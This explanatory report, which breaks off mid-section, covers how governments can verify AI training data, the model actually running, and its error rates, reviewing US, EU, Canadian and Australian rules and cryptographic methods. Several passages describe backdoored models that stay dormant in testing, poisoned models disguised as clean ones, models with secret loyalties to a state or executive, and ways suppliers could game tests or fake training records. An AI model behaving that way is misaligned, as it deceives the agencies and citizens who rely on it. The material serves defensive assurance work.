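# Technical integrity of government AI systems: training data provenance, secure execution and published error rates

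## What does technical integrity mean for a government AI system?

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to select benefit claims for checking, match faces, answer questions from the public and draft decisions. Almost all AI in use today is based on machine learning, according to *Machine learning principles*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In machine learning, a computer derives its rules from examples instead of being given them by a person. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week.

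Specialists in information security separate confidentiality (secrets stay secret), availability (the system keeps running) and integrity (nobody has corrupted it). Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour. A public body needs more than that. A benefits model that nobody has tampered with may still have learned from the wrong records, and may still flag honest claimants at a rate nobody has measured. In the fuller sense that a public body needs, technical integrity means that three claims about a system are true, and that someone other than its maker can check them:

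- The data claim: this data made the model.
- The running-model claim: the model now running is the one the agency tested.
- The error claim: the model errs at this rate.

Other fields have arrived at similar schemes. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin et al., 2025), written largely inside the US Department of Defense, bases its whole method on explicit claims, each supported by a structured argument and evidence. In cryptography, zero-knowledge proofs show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao et al., 2025) sorts eight years of research on applying these proofs to machine learning into verifiable training, testing and inference, which correspond closely to the data, error and running-model claims.

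None of the claims implies the others. A model can have a flawless record of its training data, run exactly as tested, and still be wrong about a fifth of the people it scores. But a published error rate is of little use without assurance that the model running is the one that was tested, because an error rate measured on one model is no evidence about a different one.

### Two imaginary systems

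Two invented systems make these claims concrete.

The fraud classifier belongs to a benefits agency, which has several hundred thousand old claims that investigators have marked as fraudulent or honest. A contractor uses these claims to build the classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories. It scores every new claim between 0 and 1, and any claim above 0.8 goes to an officer for a fraud check. The agency holds the model file and runs it on its own servers.

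Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). These reviews check whether claims are accurate and are not themselves fraud investigations. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals officials upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The department replied that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and it gave no rates (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

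The drafting model is a large language model, a system that produces text by predicting what comes next. It drafts replies to citizens' letters, which a member of staff edits and sends. The agency rents the model from the company that trained it and runs it on its own machines, so the agency sees only what goes in and what comes out. US agencies can already buy access this way through ChatGPT Enterprise, where OpenAI has opened its GPT-5.6 models to government work (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). How much official writing such models do is often unknown, which makes it impossible to work out how often their drafts are wrong. The British government, for example, keeps no figures on what share of its answers to parliamentary questions staff research or draft with AI, according to a minister's reply in Parallel Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026).

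### Training, fingerprints and errors

Training turns examples into a model. For the fraud classifier, the contractor's software takes an old claim, computes a score, compares the score with the investigator's mark, and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to move the score closer to the mark. It repeats this many thousands of times. The final numbers, called weights, determine how the model behaves. Inference is the use of the finished model on a new case, where the computer calculates a score from the claim and the weights. Inference normally leaves the weights unchanged. A trained model is therefore a file, which people can copy, replace or compare like any other.

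The basic tool for comparing files is the hash, a short fingerprint that is computed from a file and changes if the file changes. An agency that records the hash of the model it tested can compute the hash again a year later and check whether the two match. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved the file and that the file has not changed since. NCSC recommends both for shared datasets. Neither is evidence of quality, since a supplier can sign a bad model. A matching file on a disk also does not prove that the computer has loaded that file. A trusted execution environment, a part of a processor designed to keep code and data safe from the machine's own operator, can help by issuing a signed report of the software it has loaded.

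Hashes can also tie the data claim to a particular model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) says a training record should cover the datasets and their versions, the training code, the surrounding software, the training settings, the hardware, and the logs of the run. The developer signs these statements and binds them to the hash of the finished model, so that nobody can present them as describing another file. This doesn't prove that the statements are true. *AIBoMGen* (2026) says that model cards, the fact sheets developers publish with their models, remain "self-declared statements rather than verifiable evidence" without cryptographic checks or outside oversight.

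The fraud classifier makes a false positive error when it flags an honest claim and a false negative error when it misses a fraudulent one. The false positive rate is the share of honest claims that it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of fraudulent claims that it misses. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 spares some honest claimants but lets more fraud through. The choice of threshold therefore affects who bears the mistakes, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

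The drafting model is harder to score because its letters can be wrong in different ways. A letter may tell a widow that she qualifies for a payment when she does not, or that she does not qualify when she does, which could cost her the money. A letter may also cite a repealed rule and still reach the right answer. The agency has to decide which of these count as errors before it can calculate an error rate.

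### Why ordinary software assurance is not enough

If a programmer writes a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone with savings above a limit, a reviewer can read the rule, test cases on either side of the limit, and trace a wrong refusal to a line of code. Software security depends on this kind of understanding, as an NCSC research lead explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance*, but it is often difficult or impossible to get with machine learning.

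The fraud classifier's code is mostly a routine for multiplying and adding numbers. The code would be the same whether the contractor trained the model on honest records or falsified ones, so both versions would pass a code review. They would differ in their weights, which come from the data. NCSC tells developers to understand that "your data and its labels determine the logic of your model". Here the labels came from the investigators who marked the old claims, so their decisions in effect determined the classifier's logic.

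More testing helps, but it cannot replace the reading. Kapusta and colleagues point out that a small change in a model's input can produce a chaotic change in its output, that there is typically no formal theory to guarantee its behaviour, and that nobody can test every condition. The US standards agency, NIST, takes a similar view in a December 2025 draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). The draft describes AI behaviour as more opaque and harder to predict than that of other computer systems, and AI faults as harder to verify and diagnose.

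Someone may also have built the model to pass its tests while hiding a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The US intelligence community's research agency spent several years looking for ways to detect backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, states that they stay dormant during normal testing. Statistical inspection of the weights worked best on smaller models when inspectors had other models to compare them with, and much less well on large, complex ones. This suggests that an agency has a better chance of finding a backdoor in the fraud classifier than in the drafting model, even if the supplier hands over the drafting model's weights.

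*Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026), a guide for organisations adopting AI, argues that AI models are fundamentally software systems and that decades of established practice still apply, with some modification. Much of this is right. Access controls, change logs and signed releases protect a model file as well as they protect any other file. They can show that the file is the right one, but not how the model will handle the next claim.

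### Who or what can break integrity

A government AI system can lose integrity without being attacked. Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* reports a National Audit Office finding that HMRC, Britain's tax authority, wrongly stripped child benefit from 23,000 families. This happened because HMRC's data falsely showed that they had emigrated, and because staff had removed a check against payroll records. The reported fault was in the data and the missing check, not in AI, but a classifier trained on those records would have learned the same error. Models also learn false shortcuts from genuine data. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that always associates cows with grass, and they found that an attacker can potentially exploit such accidental flaws just like planted ones.

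A supplier knows more about its model than anyone else and has an interest in making it look good. Even the supplier may not know everything about the model, because suppliers often build on other people's datasets and models. NCSC reports that researchers altered a language model to give false output, then uploaded it to a public model library disguised as a popular clean one. A supplier's model may also serve somebody other than the customer. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes models that covertly advance the interests of a state or a company executive, and reports that one deployed model consistently consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Outside assessors are only a partial remedy if the supplier pays them. The US government relies on assessors paid this way to check its cloud providers' security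 claims, according to Dudley (2026) in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*.

An insider at the supplier or the agency already has access. Someone who labels training data can mislabel it on purpose. NCSC therefore advises agencies to vet labellers or split a dataset so that no single labeller handles all of it. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders a moderately likely source of attack. They worry about senior executives, who can override security controls, and junior engineers, who handle the data and weights every day with less scrutiny.

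Banerjee and Aarne rank foreign states first because of their budgets, motives and record of sabotaging industrial control systems. A state could poison training data by planting text on the public web in the hope that a developer will train on it, or it could replace a genuine model file with a doctored copy. The ranking is based on judgement rather than a count of incidents, and it concerns the most advanced general-purpose models. An intelligence service would gain much more from compromising a drafting model that dozens of ministries rent from one company than from compromising a regional fraud classifier.

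The last threat on the list is an ordinary, unannounced software update. If the supplier replaces the drafting model with a newer version, the agency's test results describe a model no longer in use, and the running-model claim is false even though nobody meant any harm. NCSC warns that constant legitimate change makes malicious change difficult to spot. Freezing the model does not solve the problem either. Kapusta and colleagues want periodic retesting because the cases a system handles drift away from its training data, and NIST (2026) has announced a mathematical proof that it says supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. Every update produces a new model, with a new hash and an error rate the agency has not yet measured.

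### Why government is different

Banerjee and Aarne credit market pressure with keeping AI services available, because companies lose revenue and customers when there are outages. A benefit claimant wrongly flagged by a fraud classifier can't exert that pressure, because they can't switch providers the way a customer who dislikes a bank's chatbot can change banks. Someone therefore has to require that the classifier be checked.

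Public decisions must also be open to challenge. A person who loses a benefit can ask for the reasons and contest them. If a model's score triggered the case, the useful questions are what the model learned from, which version produced the score, and how often that version is wrong. These questions correspond to the three claims, and they become hard to answer when a company owns the model. In November 2025, a British MP asked how public bodies can explain AI-driven decisions to citizens when the underlying models are proprietary. In reply, the minister pointed to the government's standard for publishing records about its algorithms (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025). Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* asks whether public services are turning into private black boxes.

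Publishing the code, weights, training data and error rates would let anyone check them, but it can also compromise security and privacy. Welfare advisers want to know which details of a claim push its score above 0.8, but fraudsters could use the same information to stay below that threshold. The training data consists of claimants' own records, which the agency has a duty to protect. NCSC acknowledges that sharing information helps other developers and that disclosure after an attack tends to improve everyone's defences. It also warns that attackers usually begin with reconnaissance, and that too much published detail about a model's performance, design or training data can help them. Even naming the public model on which an agency built its own lets an attacker practise on a copy. NCSC leaves each system's owner to weigh these benefits and risks.

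## What do governments require today?

Governments have rules that touch on all three claims, but most of them require documents, and they differ in who gets to see those documents. A rule can require a supplier or an agency to keep a record, show it to the buyer, or publish it. If the fraud classifier's contractor only has to keep a record of the training data, an investigator can ask for it after something has gone wrong. The benefits agency can use that record to choose between suppliers only if the contractor has to show it, and a claimant contesting a fraud check can use it only if somebody publishes it.

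### Whom the rules bind, and from when

The main American rule is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), a memorandum numbered M-25-21 that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025. It applies to federal agencies but not to national security systems. Its strictest duties concern "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its effects in writing, get an independent review and then keep monitoring it. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place. If a system cannot be made safe enough, the agency must stop using it.

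Whether the fraud classifier is high-impact depends on the meaning of "principal basis". The benefits agency could argue that its officer's check, not the score, is the basis for stopping a payment. A claimant could reply that the officer would not have checked the case without the score.

An agency's chief AI officer can also waive any of the practices for a particular system. The officer must first determine in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to rights or safety, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency reports the waiver to OMB and publishes a summary. The public can learn from this that an agency waived testing, but the memorandum does not entitle the public to see the results of tests that agencies do run.

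Two other OMB memoranda cover buying AI. M-25-22, issued on the same day as M-25-21, applies to contracts put out to tender since about the start of October 2025. It directs agencies to stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and to secure terms that allow continued testing. M-26-04, from December 2025, applies only to large language models. It carries out an executive order that limits agencies to models following two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Both memoranda bind agencies directly, but bind suppliers only through their contracts with agencies.

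The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies buy from, has written one such contract term, clause 552.239-7001, which took effect on 19 October 2026. The law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that the clause applies when the government buys a large language model, a chatbot or a similar product, and government data goes into or comes out of it. The clause would cover the drafting model if the agency bought it through GSA, but not the fraud classifier, which is not a language model.

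The clause is a class deviation, which lets GSA depart from its own purchasing regulation before completing formal rulemaking. It remains policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers can choose whether to add it to existing contracts.

The European Union's AI Act is a statute that binds the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them. Suppliers who break its rules on high-risk systems face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, so it probably covers the fraud classifier. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year to 2 December 2027.

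A system that enters service before the start date is generally exempt from the duties unless its design later changes significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, however, its suppliers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A government fraud classifier that goes live in November 2027 and keeps its design could therefore run for more than two and a half years before the high-risk rules applied to it.

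Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has been in force since 2019 and binds federal departments. It covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, so it applies to the fraud classifier even when an officer is involved. Its requirements become stricter across four levels of impact. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency published its AI technical standard, which is not backed by statute, in July 2025. The standard contains 42 statements on how agencies should design, train, test, run and retire AI systems, with criteria marked as required or recommended.

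| Rule | Binds | Training data | Running model | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US M-25-21 | Agencies, since April 2025 | Agency encouraged to record origins | Agency monitors performance | Agency tests high-impact AI before use |
| GSA clause | Suppliers of language models under GSA contracts, since October 2026 | System documentation shown on request | Supplier reports harmful changes within seven days | Agency may run its own tests |
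| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Suppliers and users, from December 2027 | Supplier keeps a record for regulators | Supplier must guard against tampering | Supplier declares accuracy to the buyer; often published |
| Canada's directive | Federal departments, since 2019 | Department checks and traces data | Department keeps every released version | Department tests for bias and publishes results on effectiveness |
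| Australia's standard | Addressed to agencies, since July 2025 | Agency maps where data came from | Agency keeps version records | Agency tests against criteria set beforehand |

### How the GSA clause changed

GSA released the first draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 6 March. The draft covered every kind of AI, so it would have applied to the fraud classifier. It prohibited foreign AI outright and made the contractor responsible for any company that provided, operated or licensed the AI, even one that had no contract with the government.

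Industry objected, and GSA published a second draft, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), on 17 June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the two drafts. The June draft applied only where a large language model processed government data, and it replaced the ban on foreign AI with a duty to "maximize the use of" American models. It also dropped the requirement that a system answer any lawful government request regardless of its maker's usage policies. But *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) points out that the obligations still applied to the whole supply chain, including companies that might not be party to the main contract. GSA issued the final text at the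 end of September, after more than 75 further comments.

The March and June drafts of the clause required a contractor to report a confirmed or suspected security incident within 72 hours to the contracting officer and to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and then to provide daily updates. Wiley Rein describes a 72-hour deadline in the final text for reporting a material violation of the clause itself. Under this rule, a supplier that misused government data would have to report itself even if nobody had broken in.

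The seven-day notice, which appears in all three versions, matters more for the running-model claim. The contractor must tell the government about a change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails, or makes the model's output less accurate or truthful. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) notes that the seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change, so the notice need not come before the change takes effect. Suppose the contractor updates the drafting model on 1 March and discovers on 20 March that the new version misstates eligibility rules more often. It can wait until 27 March to tell the agency, which by then will have been sending out the new version's letters for almost four weeks. If the contractor never notices the decline, or judges it immaterial, the clause does not require it to tell the agency.

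Before a planned model replacement, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the old and new models at the same time, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The benefits agency could then run the same letters through both models and compare the mistakes. Zava warns that "reasonable efforts" is not a guarantee. If another company controls the model's retirement, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and do its best to arrange access.

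The government's right to test also remained through every draft. The government may run automated assessments of the system with its own benchmarks, and it may test the product as its staff use it, with the same settings, so a supplier cannot satisfy the clause by offering a specially prepared copy. Under the March draft the contractor "must provide" the tools for this testing, but under the final clause it need only make best efforts to do so. The drafts let the government keep its test questions secret, and the June version required it to reveal them only if it acted against a contractor over bias. Secrecy has a good technical reason, because a supplier that knows the questions can train its model to pass them, but it also makes a bad result harder to contest.

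Both drafts let the government suspend a system until the supplier had dealt with its performance problems. The final clause lets the government suspend a system "at any time", so an agency that suspects something is wrong with the drafting model can switch it off before investigating. But GSA softened the financial consequences for suppliers. Will reports that if the government ends a contract because of the supplier's failings, the supplier's liability for decommissioning costs is now capped at 25% of the value of the affected order.

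### What the industry objected to

Most of the objections were about control. Palantir, which sells software platforms that run other companies' models, called it "fundamentally flawed and irrational" to hold a platform to standards for models it does not control (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir also argued that GSA had no authority to make such a rule for the whole government and that the terms were incompatible with normal commercial practice. It asked GSA to withdraw the clause.

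The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement is an association of companies that sell commercial goods and services to the federal government. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), members said they could not guarantee that another company's model was neutral, stop that company's staff from reading government prompts, or make the company disclose the steps the model took to reach an answer.

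This is a fair description of the market. A reseller cannot inspect weights it has never held, so its promise about them would provide little assurance. But the agency usually has no contract with the model's developer, so releasing the reseller from responsibility could leave nobody answerable. The final clause is a compromise. The main contractor remains responsible, but it need only use best efforts in vetting AI subcontractors, and only subcontractors that handle government data take on the clause's duties. The contractor can show compliance with, among other things, written attestations from those subcontractors. For the drafting model, the agency could therefore receive a reseller's assurance based on a developer's assurance.

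GSA also relaxed its requirements on intermediate steps. The contractor must supply a summary of the actions a system takes on the way to an answer, such as which documents it retrieved, but only where the system records them. The clause includes a warning that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The warning is sensible because a log of retrieved documents shows what the drafting model retrieved before it wrote a letter, but not why it wrote what it did.

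The other dispute was about political neutrality. The March draft asked contractors only for commercial efforts to make models follow the unbiased AI principles, while the June draft required them to "ensure" that models did. The final clause drops most of this language and requires reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, responded to the change with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that nobody can tell exactly what that covers. Her objection matters for the error claim because two honest testers could count ideological content quite differently, whereas a supplier can dispute a measured rate of wrong eligibility advice.

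### What must anyone show about training data?

The GSA clause safeguards mostly the government's own data: the prompts that officials type, the documents they upload and the answers they receive. The March draft let agencies request documents including system cards, known biases and performance figures, but it did not list a record of where the training data came from. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties, and developers often treat the make-up of their training data as a trade secret.

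OMB memorandum M-25-21 only encourages agencies, where practicable, to document the provenance of data used to train or operate the AI they buy. Another OMB memorandum, M-26-04, requires agencies to obtain a model, system or data card from the supplier, so a supplier may provide a model card that describes its training data in one sentence. The executive order behind M-26-04 also directs agencies to avoid, where practicable, making suppliers disclose weights or other sensitive technical data.

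The EU will demand much more. Article 10 of the AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to manage their training, validation and testing data. They must address where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned it, what biases it may contain and what is missing. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The fraud classifier's supplier would have to ask whether investigators had checked some groups of claimants more often than others, because past fraud labels can reflect whom investigators checked as well as who committed fraud.

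Most of the resulting record stays with the supplier, which must keep its technical documentation for ten years and show it to regulators on request. Regulators can also demand access to the datasets. The buyer is entitled to less, because Article 13 requires the system's instructions to include information about the training data only where appropriate. An EU database gives the public a brief description of the data the system uses. Developers of general-purpose models such as the drafting model must separately publish a summary of their training content, which shows the main kinds of source but has far too little detail to trace a particular document.

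Canada and Australia make the agency responsible for the data its system uses. A Canadian department must check that this data is relevant, accurate and up to date, and be able to trace it. Australian agencies should map their data's supply chain. Both duties are practical for the fraud classifier, since the agency owns the old claims. An agency that rents the drafting model cannot trace text that the developer collected from the web, so it must rely on what the developer discloses. China goes further in one respect, with a standard that has generative AI providers check samples of their training data.

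Neither the American rules nor the AI Act requires a supplier to tie its data record to the finished model with a hash and a signature. Nor do they require the record to be supplied as an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the system's models, datasets, software and suppliers. A contractor could describe one dataset and train on another without the paperwork revealing it. Governments in the United States therefore have to trust the supplier's account of its data almost entirely, and from December 2027 those in the EU will have to trust it until a regulator decides to check.

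### What must anyone show about the running model?

Canada has the most concrete rule. When a department uses proprietary software in an automated decision system, it must obtain and safeguard every released version. The government must also keep the right to test those versions in an audit, investigation or court case, and to let outsiders examine them. If a claimant challenges a decision from two years ago, the department should be able to retrieve the version that was in use. The rule works well for a classifier delivered as a file, but it is hard to apply to a rented language model whose developer never releases the weights.

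Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, the supplier must take measures against data poisoning and tampering with ready-made components. Suppliers must also identify the system's version in their documentation, and a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. For most systems on the high-risk list, the supplier carries out this assessment itself. These duties should make tampering less likely, but they do not give a benefits agency a way to confirm that the classifier currently scoring its claims is the one the supplier assessed.

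The American rules depend on agencies noticing a change in a system's behaviour. M-25-21 requires continued monitoring of high-impact systems, and the GSA clause adds the seven-day notice and the right to test. An agency that reruns the same benchmark every month may detect that the drafting model has got worse. It could easily miss a change that affects only letters about widows' benefits if few of its test letters concern those benefits. Under Australia's standard, agencies should keep version records, which show what the agency meant to install.

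None of these rules requires remote attestation, in which a trusted execution environment issues a signed report of the software it is running. When a model runs on the supplier's machines, the agency must therefore rely on the supplier's word about which model is running, apart from what it can infer from the outputs.

### What must anyone show about errors?

The rules require more evidence about performance, and some of it comes from the agency. M-25-21 requires testing that reflects how a high-impact system will be used. It also encourages agencies to check that suppliers have not trained on the test data, which would inflate the score. An agency without access to the model or its code must test in another way, for example by sending queries and studying the answers. It may also send test cases to the supplier and receive the results. This is much weaker, because the supplier could run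 the cases on a better model or correct the answers before returning them.

Under Articles 13 and 15 of the AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system must state in the instructions how accurate the system is, which metrics were used and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. The Act sets no minimum accuracy and leaves the supplier considerable freedom in choosing the metric. The fraud classifier's contractor might declare that the model is 96% accurate without giving its false positive rate. A benefits agency that wants that rate would do well to require it in the contract.

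Declared accuracy can also become public. Article 49 requires suppliers to register most high-risk systems in the EU database before selling them, and public authorities to register their use. The supplier's entry includes the electronic instructions for use, which contain the accuracy declaration. Welfare advisers could then look up the fraud classifier's declared accuracy without a freedom of information request. However, the supplier measures that accuracy on data it chose, and the people in that data may differ from the agency's claimants.

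Canada's directive requires a department to test its data and model for unintended bias before launch, monitor the results afterwards, and publish both an impact assessment and information on how effectively the system meets its aims. A department can do all of this without publishing a false positive or false negative rate. American rules do not require agencies to publish these rates either. OMB requires an annual inventory of AI uses, and under GSA's testing right, only the government receives the results. Australia's standard requires agencies to define success before they test, which at least makes it harder to pick a flattering measure after seeing the results.

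The EU's publication rule has a large exception. Suppliers of systems for law enforcement, migration and border control register in a section of the database that is closed to the public, and they do not have to file the instructions for use. A police force that buys a face-matching system will receive its declared accuracy, but the public cannot look up that figure in the register.

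## How can a supplier show what data a model was trained on?

Under today's rules, most agencies get only a supplier's own description of its training data. A supplier can offer better evidence, ranging from signed files to mathematical proofs. The stronger kinds generally cost more, and researchers have so far tried them only on fairly small models.

The supplier has to show that the model learned from the data the supplier names, and from nothing else. Showing that no other data was used is much harder. For example, a contractor could train the fraud classifier on all of the agency's old claims, as agreed, and then add a purchased file of credit records that it never mentions.

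### Bills of materials

The easiest evidence to provide is a written list. Many software companies already supply a bill of materials, which names a program's components so that users can tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets. In 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries agreed on the minimum it should contain. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, the 13 May 2026 notice from the French agency ANSSI, presents this minimum as a guide to what people can reasonably expect from such a list.

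The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group sorts the entries into seven clusters, which cover the list itself, the system as a whole, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security measures and its performance. The dataset cluster has ten fields: name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, dependencies and licence. Provenance, the most demanding field, covers where the data came from, who created the dataset, how the data was collected, cleaned and labelled and, for synthetic data, how it was generated.

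For the fraud classifier, the contractor would name the agency's case system as the source, describe how it removed duplicates, and state that fraud investigators supplied the labels. If the agency later discovered that one regional office had mislabelled its cases for years, it could search its lists for every model trained on that office's records. The lists would help less with the error claim, because the performance cluster gives examples such as uptime, response time and resistance to manipulation but has no field for a false positive rate.

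The elements are voluntary, and the working group warns that a list "by itself is not sufficient" to make the supply chain more secure. It wants agencies to connect the lists to vulnerability scanners and security bulletins. The American agency CISA followed in July with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which covers all software and notes that AI systems may need additional elements.

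The main objection to a bill of materials is that it contains only what its author chose to include. A contractor that wants to hide the credit records can leave them out, and a reader has no way to notice. The G7 format has separate fields for the list's author and the model's producer, so the author need not be the developer. An author who has no access to the model file should enter its hash as "unknown". A reseller could therefore give the agency a complete list for the drafting model that contains nothing the agency can compare with a real file.

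The author is also supposed to sign the list. The signature makes a false entry easier to punish under the contract, but doesn't guarantee that the list is accurate.

### Signed datasets and models

The supplier can sign the dataset files themselves so that the agency can check them. It computes a hash of every file, lists the hashes in one short document and signs that document. Anyone who has the files can then check them against the document. The supplier can sign the model in the same way. Signing adds very little work, since an ordinary computer can hash even large files quickly.

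Signing the dataset and the model protects the agency from an outsider who swaps files on their way from the supplier, but offers little protection from the supplier. The two signatures don't show that the model was trained on that dataset. The supplier can claim this by signing a training record that contains the hashes of both files, as *Attesting LLM Pipelines* recommends, but the agency still has to trust that the claim is true.

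The agency owns the old claims used to train the fraud classifier, so it should hash and sign the export itself before handing it to the contractor. If the contractor later presents a different file as the training data, the hashes won't match. The agency cannot do the same for the drafting model, whose developer gathered the text long before the agency became a customer.

### Reading a sample

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which has applied since November 2025 to generative AI services offered to the public, requires checks on samples of training data. People must read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must pass. The provider must also run keyword filters, classifiers or similar tools over a random sample of at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. An item fails if it contains illegal or otherwise prohibited content, so the checks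 cover the data's content and not its origin.

A sample of 4,000 items is big enough to estimate how common bad material is. If 4% of a dataset is bad, 95% of such samples will put the figure between about 3.4% and 4.6%, whether the dataset has a million items or a billion. The sample is much worse at finding rare items. If someone has planted 500 harmful documents among ten million, the chance that the sample includes any of them is about 18%. Even if it does, the person reading a planted document may think it harmless, and finding one would not by itself fail the dataset, because the rule tolerates 160 failures.

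Reading the sample takes a few weeks, which is manageable for any serious developer. But the provider also prepares the dataset from which the sample is drawn. It can remove the worst material before the inspection and put it back for training, or keep drawing samples until one passes. To prevent this, an inspector needs the provider to freeze the dataset before anyone chooses the sample.

### Committing to the data in advance

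A commitment does this without revealing the data. Suppose the training data consists of four files, A, B, C and D. The supplier hashes each file. It joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result, then does the same with C and D. Finally, it joins the two new hashes and hashes them once more. If H stands for the hash function, the last step gives a single short string, the root:

root = H( H( H(A), H(B) ), H( H(C), H(D) ) )

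The supplier publishes the root, or deposits it with the agency, before training begins. Cryptographers call this structure a hash tree or Merkle tree.

Later an inspector asks to see file C. The supplier hands over C with two hashes, H(D) and the joint hash of A and B. The inspector hashes C, joins the result to H(D) and hashes the pair, then joins that hash to the joint hash of A and B and hashes once more. If the result matches the published root, C is the file the supplier committed to. The inspector learns nothing about the contents of the other three files. Each extra hash doubles the number of files the method can cover, so for a million files the supplier needs to hand over only 20 hashes.

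Under a sampling rule, the inspector could now pick file numbers at random, and the supplier could not swap the files afterwards. A hash tree can also show that a file is not in the set, if the supplier sorts the hashes before building the tree. The supplier then reveals the two neighbouring hashes that the file's hash would have to fall between.

Personal data needs an extra precaution. If each file is one benefit claim with a few predictable fields, someone who knows the claimant could guess the contents, hash the guess and check whether the result matches the supplier's hash. The supplier can prevent this by adding a long random number to each file before hashing it.

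The fraud classifier's contractor could build a hash tree in an afternoon at almost no cost. But the tree would only identify a set of files. The contractor could build it from the agency's claims and then train on both the claims and the credit records, so a file's absence from the tree is no evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. Somebody would have to check the training itself to show that a file wasn't used.

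### Checking the training run afterwards

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) explains why it is impractical to check a model by retraining it from the committed files and comparing the weights. Small irregularities in the hardware mean that no two runs end with exactly the same weights. A government that repeated every run would also have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined.

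Their alternative, called proof of training data, relies on checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers routinely save during training. The supplier gives an auditor the data, the training code and all of the checkpoints. The auditor then tests whether each checkpoint could have resulted from training the previous one on the data that the supplier says it used between the two.

A dishonest supplier could try to fabricate a training history that ends in the right model. Training starts from random weights and normally takes the examples in random order, and a computer generates both from a number called the seed. If the supplier can choose the weights and order itself, it could start with supposedly random weights that are already close to the finished model's. It could also arrange or alter the examples to push the weights in the direction it needs.

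Choi and colleagues take this freedom away by computing the seed from the data. The supplier hashes every example, joins all the hashes with a random number r of its own, and hashes the result:

seed = H( H(example 1), H(example 2), …, H(example n), r )

If the supplier changes one character in one example, it gets an entirely different seed, and so different starting weights and a different data order. The checkpoints fit only the order in which the supplier actually used the data, so the supplier cannot later claim they came from another dataset, which would require another order. The number r lets an honest developer run several experiments on the same data. Choi and colleagues suggest using a hash tree here, so that the supplier could reveal only the part of the data that the auditor needs.

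#### The memorisation test

The auditor still needs a cheap way to tell whether a checkpoint came from real training. Choi and colleagues found one in a habit of language models. Immediately after training on a piece of text, a model predicts that text a little better than comparable text it has never seen, and the advantage then fades. They measure it against a set of examples that the supplier kept out of training:

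memorisation of an example = average error on the held-out examples − error on this example

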